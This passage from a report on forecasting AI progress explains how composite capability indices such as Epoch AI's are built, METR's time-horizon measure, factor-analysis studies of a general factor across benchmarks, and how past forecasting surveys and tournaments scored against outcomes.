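The raw numbers have no natural zero or unit. The expected scores would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI therefore uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as anchors with fixed scores. In the example, A and B are the anchors, with scores of 130 and 150, so each raw unit equals 10 points and C scores 170.

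C's index score of 170 depends on the assumption about slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, B would be only half a unit below its difficulty and C half a unit above, and C's index score would be 160. Four scores are not enough to determine which slope is right. That would require more models that took both tests, so the index needs many models with benchmarks in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%.

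### From test results to published scores

Epoch AI adjusts benchmark scores before fitting its index. According to its *Included benchmarks*, a score equal to random guessing becomes zero, so 70% on a test with four options per question becomes (70 − 25) ÷ 75, or 60%. Epoch AI also lowers the maximum score to account for faulty questions. It found errors in 43% of the questions in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, a set of hard mathematics problems, so a score of 40% there becomes 40 ÷ 57, or 70%. If a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, the index uses the best result.

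Until November 2026, Epoch AI calculated the index from a single best fit. It now uses a Bayesian model to estimate the range of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores, and publishes each AI model's average with a 90% interval. The Bayesian model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes less noise when the expected score is near 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 points around an expected 50%, they scatter by 6 around an expected 90%.

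Neither version uses release dates or computing power, so any steady rise in the index over time comes from the test results and not from an assumption of steady progress.

The choice of benchmarks implicitly weights a composite score, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. The *Rosetta Stone* paper points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it roughly double the influence. It also warns that the newest and hardest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because almost every model tested so far has scored near zero on them.

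### An index with chosen weights

Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests, including HLE-Diamond and several coding and office-work benchmarks. A weighted average is easier to explain than a fitted model, but the choice of weights affects the apparent trend. The table applies two sets of weights to the invented models above, using expected scores for the tests that A and C did not take.

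| Model | Epoch method | Equal weights | 80% weight on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 27.5 | 14 |
| B | 150 | 57.5 | 39 |
| C | 170 | 85.5 | 78 |

If the three models came out a year apart, progress would look steady by the Epoch method, slightly slower in the second year with equal weights, and much faster in the second year with most of the weight on the hard benchmark. The evenness of the Epoch column follows from the assumed S-curve, so it isn't proof that the column is right. A forecast that extends any of these trends depends partly on how the publisher chose to build the score.

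The September 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis index shows how much those choices can matter. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with a score of 66. Eight days later, it gave the same model 53. The new OpenAI model was fourth on the old version, according to the scores listed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Before the revision | After the revision |
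|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

The revision lowered Fable 5.1's score by 13 points but GPT-6 Astra's by only 8, which moved Astra from fourth place to a tie for first. A forecast of which company would lead the index in mid-September could have been right under one version and wrong under the other. No constant correction would convert the old scores into the new ones, because each model lost a different amount.

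Testers also have to decide what counts as the model's own work. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in the index to an older model. Some testers counted those answers, and others tried to measure Fable 5 alone.

### The trend and its break

The *Rosetta Stone* paper used the method to forecast capability in October 2028. Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Extending that trend for three years gave a forecast of about 4.4 units.

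The paper's units can be roughly converted to the index's points using the two anchor models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 units and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 points. The forecast is therefore a rise of about 13 points a year, to about 192 in October 2028.

The paper also searched for a change of pace and found one in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that and by 0.69 a year afterwards, almost twice as fast. The forecast of 4.4 units used a single rate of 0.55 a year, which covers both periods. The later rate would give about 4.8 units, or just over 200 points. That is about 10 points higher than the single-rate forecast.

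This detection was weak evidence on its own, because the paper's method reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases when it searched artificial data that contained none. Extending the index back to December 2021 also produced a break in April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year, although scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea in a way closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and used each to predict later models' scores, then repeated this as it added observations one at a time. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The report judged them mainly by their errors within six months of the last data point used in the fit.

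A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for earlier models, predicted the index best. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Paired lines also did best for METR's time horizon and for an index built from mathematics tests. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the report could not determine the growth rate. The choice of curve makes little difference six months ahead, but a straight line and a hyperbola give very different predictions for 2030.

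The pair of lines relies on hindsight, because it treats reasoning models as a separate group, and nobody outside the companies could have drawn the second line before the first of those models came out in September 2024. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tried a forecast from that moment and found that a single line slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

WeirdML was the exception, as an index built from its results alone showed no acceleration and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives models five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Still, the trend in this one component may have lasted while the trend in the broad index broke.

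### The frontier in late 2026

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best index score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Extending the reasoning-model trend gave a forecast of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, the top of that range.

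| Forecast for mid-November 2026 | Data up to | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in non-reasoning models | February 2025 | 146 | 28 too low |
| *Rosetta Stone* rate of 0.55 units a year | Autumn 2025 | about 167 | about 7 too low |
| Trend in reasoning models | September 2026 | 168 | 6 too low |

The last forecast looked less than three months ahead and the second looked more than a year ahead, but their errors were almost the same. The best score had been 162.5 since June, and by late August it was about 2.5 points below the trend. Less than three months later it was 6 points above. If scores move in jumps like this, a short lead time doesn't help much unless the forecaster knows which models are about to come out.

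The jumps have varied a lot. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and when Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 the record rose by only 0.3 points, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right for that year. No later model has led for much more than three months.

Some of the rise to 174 may come from a change in how the index is calculated. The September trend used the old method, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the switch to the Bayesian model to 4 November. Both versions use the same two anchors, but Fable 5.2 is well beyond them, scoring 24 points above GPT-5, which is more than the distance between the anchors. If the new method had made the raw gap between the two anchor models 5% wider and changed nothing else, Fable 5.2 would score about 173 instead of 174, and a gap 5% narrower would give about 175. A fair check of the forecast would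 recalculate the trend with the new method.

Even a correct forecast of the index gives little indication of whether a model can do a job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the index in mid-November, when Epoch AI tested them and four other models on its own staff's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, included a question about the index in its forecasting survey for 2026. Around the start of the year, the highest score Epoch AI had published was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro. By late 2026 the record was 174, so a forecast of no change would have been 20 points too low. Adding the recent trend of 15 points a year would have given 169, still 5 points too low. To beat that trend forecast, a participant had to expect progress to speed up again. The record could still rise in the few weeks left in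 the year.

### When additions change the target

The list of benchmarks has grown from 38 in the paper to 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview* and then to 59. Seven of the additions came in a single update in summer 2026. New benchmarks can favour different models, and adding them can change existing scores.

| Model | Earlier score | Score in September 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (around the end of 2025) | 153.1 |
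| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (around the end of 2025) | 153.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 (around the end of 2025) | 143.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (June 2026, as ProPakistani reported) | 162.5 |

Most of these changes are between 1 and 3 points, or roughly one to two months of progress at the recent rate. They are small compared with a forecast error of 6 or 7 points, and far smaller than the changes to the Artificial Analysis index. Adding benchmarks to a fitted scale changes scores less than replacing benchmarks in an average, because the fitted model accounts for how hard the new tests are.

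Small revisions can still change the order of models with close scores. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points at first, but GPT-5.2 is now slightly ahead. The best model of 2025 in the September data is GPT-5.2 Pro, with 155.1, which had no score when Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. A question about the best score at the end of a year should therefore state whether it includes models released before the deadline but scored afterwards.

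The published intervals are wider than most of the revisions. In September, Fable 5's interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. The index may be too imprecise to settle a disagreement of a few points between two forecasters.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is between a component and a composite index. It summarises many tasks, but most of them are in software. METR finds out or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, lets a model attempt it, and records whether the model succeeds. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the one in the Epoch index:

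chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × d))

Here b is the steepness of the curve, and d is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the model's 50% horizon. For example, if a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a steepness of 0.6, a 2-hour task must double twice to reach 8 hours, so d is 2 and the model's chance of success is 77%.

| Length of task for a person | d | Chance of success |
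|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 | 92% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 77% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 32 hours | −2 | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. Here it is about 1.6 hours, which is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon of 8 hours. A later model with the same 50% horizon but more consistent performance, with a steepness of 1, would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. Forecasts for the two horizons can therefore differ even for the same model and tasks, so a forecast of "the time horizon" needs to specify the success rate.

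METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and then found that it had doubled about every four months in 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and at the second, by a factor of 8. Going from seven months to four is a 75% speed-up, while Epoch AI's analysis estimated a 40% speed-up starting in October 2024.

According to Globaia, a group that makes science graphics, the time horizon measured by METR rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is about 15 doublings in seven years, or one every six months or so. The old trend of doubling every seven months had fitted several years of data well, but extending it from 2 seconds gives about 3 hours for April 2026, which is too low by a factor of more than five.

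The time horizon and the Epoch index have moved closely together. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon across models. The median of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test explained 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both scores, and a close fit is easier to get with so few. The index's lead over the median benchmark supports the view that a broad index is a better guide to a new measure than a typical component. But the paper compared existing models, so it did not test forecasts of future ones. The index now includes METR's time horizon among its 59 benchmarks, so some of the future agreement between the two will be automatic.

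Converting index points into a time horizon magnifies errors. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 6-point miss in November would be a factor of 2.3 in hours. The paper's forecast for October 2028 corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of round-the-clock work, because the paper's formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, close to a full working year.

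No current measurement could confirm a figure like that. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours less reliable, and April's estimate of roughly 17 hours already exceeds that. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it completes, and very long tasks are expensive to write and to time. If the estimate rested on only ten tasks near the horizon, solving six instead of four would make the estimated horizon about 2.5 times as long, given the steepness in the example above.

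Under the 5-point rule, Fable 5.2 should have a time horizon about 28 times as long as GPT-5's, because it scores 24 points higher. GPT-5's was a few hours, so the estimate is at least several working days, far above the range in which METR trusts its readings. Time horizon forecasts for the coming year therefore depend partly on whether METR can build long enough tasks in time.

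## Whether one score measures one thing

A forecaster can extend the trend in an index with confidence only if its benchmarks improve together, because otherwise the trend depends on which ones the publisher included. The scale also has to keep the same meaning over time, because otherwise a rise may come from a change in the test.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers use factor analysis to check whether benchmarks move together. It explains the correlations between many scores by a few hidden quantities, called factors. The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, explained the pattern.

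Suppose many AI models take three tests. Each test has a loading, which measures how closely its scores follow a shared factor. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produce correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers start with the correlations and find the loadings that fit them best. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. A factor that accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks is called a general factor.

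Correlations in real data never fit one factor exactly, so the researcher has to decide how many factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, is to keep a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

A general factor does not prove that a single ability exists. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Early AI models were weak at almost everything and later ones are strong at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that covers several years.

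### How strong the general factor is

Every study of this kind has found a strong general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. In people, it usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

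Part of the gap comes from the tests. Six of them had more than 500 questions each, so luck had little effect on those scores. Among the other six, which had about 50 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. All the tests were also text-based, while a full human intelligence test includes spatial problems.

Later studies used other models and benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from a hard subset of BIG-bench. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied major model releases from 2019 to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 12 from the same company.

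| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of common variation |

Common variation is the variation that the fitted factors explain together, excluding whatever is specific to one benchmark. The first factor's share of it therefore depends on how many factors the researcher fits, and is 100% by definition if there is only one. Zhu fitted three factors and Kearns fitted five.

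Zhu's study is the most useful for current forecasts because it covers recent models. It uses the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which had 421 model configurations, with the same model at two reasoning settings counted twice. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking tasks. Parallel analysis, which compares each factor with its counterpart in random data, kept one factor. The first factor was more than five times as strong as its random counterpart, while the second was weaker than its own.

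Release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the linear trend over release date from each score and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With 96 configurations, the size of this fall is very uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Scores on different benchmarks are therefore correlated partly because they all improve over time, but a model that scores high for its release date on one benchmark also tends to do so on the others.

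The shares depend heavily on how researchers process the scores. Zhu's 74.5% became 90.2% with only one configuration per model, and 91.8% after a log-odds transformation, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. But in Kearns, the same kind of transformation split one dominant factor of 72% into three of 41%, 37% and 14%.

Kearns argued that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size, and that adding size to the analysis removed it. But the transformed scores split into almost the same three factors with or without size in the analysis, so the transformation seems to have caused the split. The first factor rises at smaller model sizes and covers simple tasks such as counting objects, while the third appears mostly in the largest models and covers tasks with many steps. Kearns interpreted the factors as separate capabilities, but they may partly reflect how hard the tasks are.

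### Evidence for more than one ability

A good summary index can still leave out useful information. Zhu tested this by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. One method used only the average of the eleven scores, as a simple index would, and another used three factors estimated from them.

| | Average of the other scores | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
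| Typical error, in standard deviations | 0.474 | 0.433 |
| Share of variation explained | 77% | 81% |

Predicting with three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a skill score of about 0.17. The gain was just as large with one configuration per model. Three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better than the average did.

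However, the gain appeared only with linear methods, which add up weighted predictors. With tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.18 to 0.23. Zhu points out that the tree-based methods predicted the benchmarks less accurately anyway, and 96 cases are few for such methods. But the research plan Zhu wrote before collecting the data did not specify a method, so the case for several factors rests partly on a choice made later.

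The test also predicted scores of existing models, using other models from the same leaderboard. Kearns came closer to real forecasting by fitting each task on the lowest 80% of scores and predicting the highest 20%. The average squared error rose from 0.86 on the scores used for fitting to 1.16 on the held-out ones. On a task that involves working out when events happened, it rose from 1.7 to 5.9. A relationship that holds among weaker models may therefore predict the scores of stronger ones poorly.

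Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began training reasoning models. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for models from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, so chance could explain much of the change.

A narrower spread of ability could also explain it. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared ability and separate noise with a variance of 1. If the shared ability has a variance of 9 across models, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. If its variance is only 1, the correlation is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. With four equally correlated benchmarks, the first factor's share of the variance is (1 + 3r) ÷ 4, where r is the correlation. That share is about 93% in the first case and 63% in the second. These figures almost match Krakauer's, although the benchmarks measure the same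 single ability in both cases.

Comparing AI models with people gives stronger evidence against a single scale. Most people do very well on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single scale cannot rank people above models on one test and below them on the other. In September 2026, outside researchers published a version of the Epoch index with four scales instead of one. They named the scales fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. The best models score above every group of people on scientific knowledge but below experts on fluid intelligence, so the date at which AI catches up with experts depends on the scale.

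The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version, but it needed much stronger assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added two rules. The first is that more expert groups of people do at least as well as less expert groups on every skill. The second nudges each new release above the previous one in the same model family, by more when more time separates them. This builds progress over time into the scale, so a steady trend on these axes is weaker evidence than a steady trend in the original index, which ignores release dates.

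The four-axis model also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one on the same benchmark. The researchers tried a version closer to a bottleneck, where a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but its calculations did not converge. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar mixture of one large factor and some smaller ones. One factor explained almost 70% of the variation in its data, but parallel analysis kept up to three factors.

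### Smooth trends and shared errors

A strong general factor makes an index smooth. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair had that correlation, about 98% of the variation in the average of the 12 benchmarks would come from what they share, so averaging 12 other similar benchmarks would give nearly the same ranking.

It also means that a forecaster's errors are correlated across benchmarks. Krakauer's date adjustment gives a rough idea of how strongly. Removing a straight-line trend over time from a score leaves the error that a forecaster using that line would have made. The correlation between these errors averaged 0.71 across the five benchmarks. At that correlation, averaging 20 benchmarks would reduce the typical error by only 15%, compared with 78% if the errors were independent.

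The 0.71 correlation probably overstates the shared error in forecasts of the best score. Krakauer's sample includes weaker models that came out at about the same time as stronger ones, and a weak model falls below the trend on almost every benchmark. If the correlation were 0.35, averaging 20 benchmarks would reduce the error by 38%.

Forecasters can easily read too much into agreement between benchmarks. If ten benchmarks all rise faster than expected in the same quarter, the cause may be one new training method, which would make the ten results closer to one piece of evidence than ten. A smooth past trend also gives limited reassurance, because a change in the pace of progress shared across benchmarks, like the one that followed the first reasoning models, affects the whole index at once.

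### Saturation

The second condition, that the scale keeps its meaning, often fails because the best models score close to a benchmark's maximum. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time, and the curves level off at about 94% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 92% on GPQA Diamond.

The benchmarks that best define the legacy axis of the four-axis index have no results for models released after mid-2024. Current models' positions on that axis therefore come from the assumptions about model families, not from test results.

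Saturation also affects METR's time horizon, even though hours have no maximum. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much its estimates depend on choices in the analysis. Its collection had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the strongest model it had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, mostly because it removed five machine learning tasks on which the model did very well. The difference equals about three months of progress at the recent rate.

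Results on easy tasks can also change the estimate. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. With plenty of long tasks, the data near 50% would determine the crossing point, but when that point is close to the length of the longest tasks in the collection, it depends more on the shape of the curve. METR found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

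### Moving to a new version of a test

When a publisher replaces a test, forecasters can convert old scores into new ones by fitting a line to the results of models tested on both versions. The slope is how many units the new score rises for each one-unit rise in the old score. If the slope is 1, the versions differ only by a constant and a trend has the same pace on both; otherwise, the pace differs.

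In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon with version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 (METR, 2026). These changes more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The update therefore raised the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's from about 26 to about 61.

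Costa fitted a line to the horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1, and found that each doubling on version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.206 doublings on version 1.1. Using version 1.0, METR had estimated that the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Dividing 165 by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found using version 1.1.

In this example, a model has a 4-hour horizon on both versions, and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 128 hours, five doublings away. The table uses Costa's estimate and the ends of its 95% interval.

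| Slope | Days per doubling on the new version | Days until 128 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 825 |
| 1.021 | 162 | 808 |
| 1.206 | 137 | 684 |
| 1.390 | 119 | 594 |

With a slope of 1.206, the forecast date comes 141 days earlier than on the old version. For a target ten doublings away, it would come 282 days earlier, so the gap grows with lead time. A constant difference between the versions would shift every forecast date by the same amount. For example, if the new version halved every reading, every date would come one doubling, or 165 days, later.

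METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an old and a new version of the time horizon measure. A horizon of 128 hours on the old version corresponds to about 260 hours on the new one, so "a horizon of 128 hours" refers to two different levels of ability, and the same progress can give two different dates for reaching it. A forecast has to specify which version it uses.

Costa's slope is uncertain because it is based on only seven systems and its interval only just excludes 1. Ordinary line fitting also treats the old scores as exact, so random errors in them tend to make the fitted slope too low. METR's longer trend still shows a doubling about every 196 days since 2019, but it doesn't resolve this uncertainty. METR did not measure any model from before 2023 on the new version, so the oldest points in the trend are still scores from the old version.

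For percentage scores, the slope also depends on whether the forecaster uses plain percentages or log-odds. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In plain percentages the slope was 1.31, so a gain of 10 points on MMLU went with about 13 on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds it was 0.98, so the gap between the two scores looks constant on that scale. The two tests also differ in their questions and answer options, so neither slope proves that they measure the same ability.

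Linking the two versions more precisely requires testing more models on both. Costa calculates that samples of this size can reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models. METR remeasured 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0, partly because some were no longer available. Publishers could estimate the slope much more precisely by running a fixed group of open models on every new version.

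### Gaps in the public record

Costa's audit, which covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, examined among other things whether a forecaster could predict the time horizon from training compute instead of the date. Only seven of the systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Most of the missing data follows company policy. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no compute estimate. A forecaster who fits a curve to the seven is working with older closed models and cannot assume that the other systems would look similar.

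The measurements also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. These appear to be the 50% and 80% success horizons for each of 26 systems, and METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve. Costa selected the 62 systems for this analysis, so the percentages describe that sample, not AI evaluation as a whole. A different selection would include more results from Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI, for example.

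Within the sample, though, the concentration matters for the same reason a strong general factor does. If METR's tasks are easier for AI than ordinary work of the same length, all 52 results will be too high, and more measurements from the same tasks will not reveal the error. A second group that measured the same systems on its own long tasks could show how much of the trend comes from METR's choice of tasks.

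## Scored forecasts of specific benchmarks and tasks

Fitting a trend to past scores shows how regular progress has been, but only forecasts recorded in advance show whether anyone anticipated it. Since 2016, several groups have collected such forecasts for individual tasks and benchmarks, covering periods from a few months to several decades. The target dates for many of these forecasts have now passed.

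### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. The tasks included folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

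Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years later. He allowed a year for a laboratory to do the work, so he compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years with what AI developers had publicly achieved. He judged that AI had managed 10 of the tasks, and that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

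Levermore also scored altered versions of the forecasts. The researchers would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. When he gave each task the dates forecast for another task picked at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers seem to have known something about which tasks would come first.

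The researchers scored only slightly better than a forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be. That forecaster could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The researchers did rank the tasks roughly correctly, since AI managed four of the eight tasks to which they gave at least a 50% chance and only six of the other 24. But Levermore's method treats those 24 as having a 10% chance each, and AI succeeded at a quarter of them. Some of that overconfidence comes from the method, which rounds down, so that a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after six counts as 10%. A finer calculation would probably improve the researchers' score a little.

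In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts put the same questions to about 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken the earlier survey. Their forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compared both surveys with events and found that nine tasks had arrived earlier than the 2022 group's median date and none later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date. Some of these tasks had been done before the survey. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027.

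Respondents may have suspected a trick when they saw a task that AI had already managed. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey, and Alexander's judges ruled that it could do five more of the tasks, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away. The order in which the researchers expected AI to manage the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

Alexander's explanation is that people who have no detailed model of a problem choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. If "hard but not impossible" sounds like six years, a researcher will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first answer looks prescient and the second looks foolish, although both came from the same six-year guess. The surveys partly fit this explanation, since the median forecast date for a task became three years later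 over the six years between them. The 2016 researchers forecast 2023 for the history essay, which Alexander judged exactly right, and the 2022 researchers forecast 2025.

Timing may therefore explain much of the 2016 score. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When asked in 2016 when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, respondents said ten years, but when asked for the probability that it would do so within ten years, they said 27.5%. A discrepancy of that size comes from the forecasters rather than from any unpredictability in AI.

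### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included both subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments on world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks or contests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and MMLU is a general knowledge test that models have since saturated. The fourth question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities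 each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. More likely, they misjudged the general pace of progress, and that one mistake affected every forecast.

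The participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants were no more accurate than the no-change and trend baselines. Both baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Most of the questions were not about AI, so the result does not show how the baselines would have done on benchmarks alone. A forecast of no change would have been poor on those.

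The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline and no evidence that it beat the trend baseline. As with consensus forecasts of GDP, taking the median could not correct a belief that most participants shared, such as the belief in 2022 that AI would improve slowly.

### One year ahead

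Forecasts with a shorter lead time were much more accurate. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked the public to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year, along with the combined revenue of three AI companies. Most of the 421 participants came through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers.

Besides FrontierMath, the survey covered four benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, on which a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions, and SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real software faults. Revenue, the only economic aggregate in the table, is annualised, meaning that the current rate of earning is scaled up to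 a full year.

| Target | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of change foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
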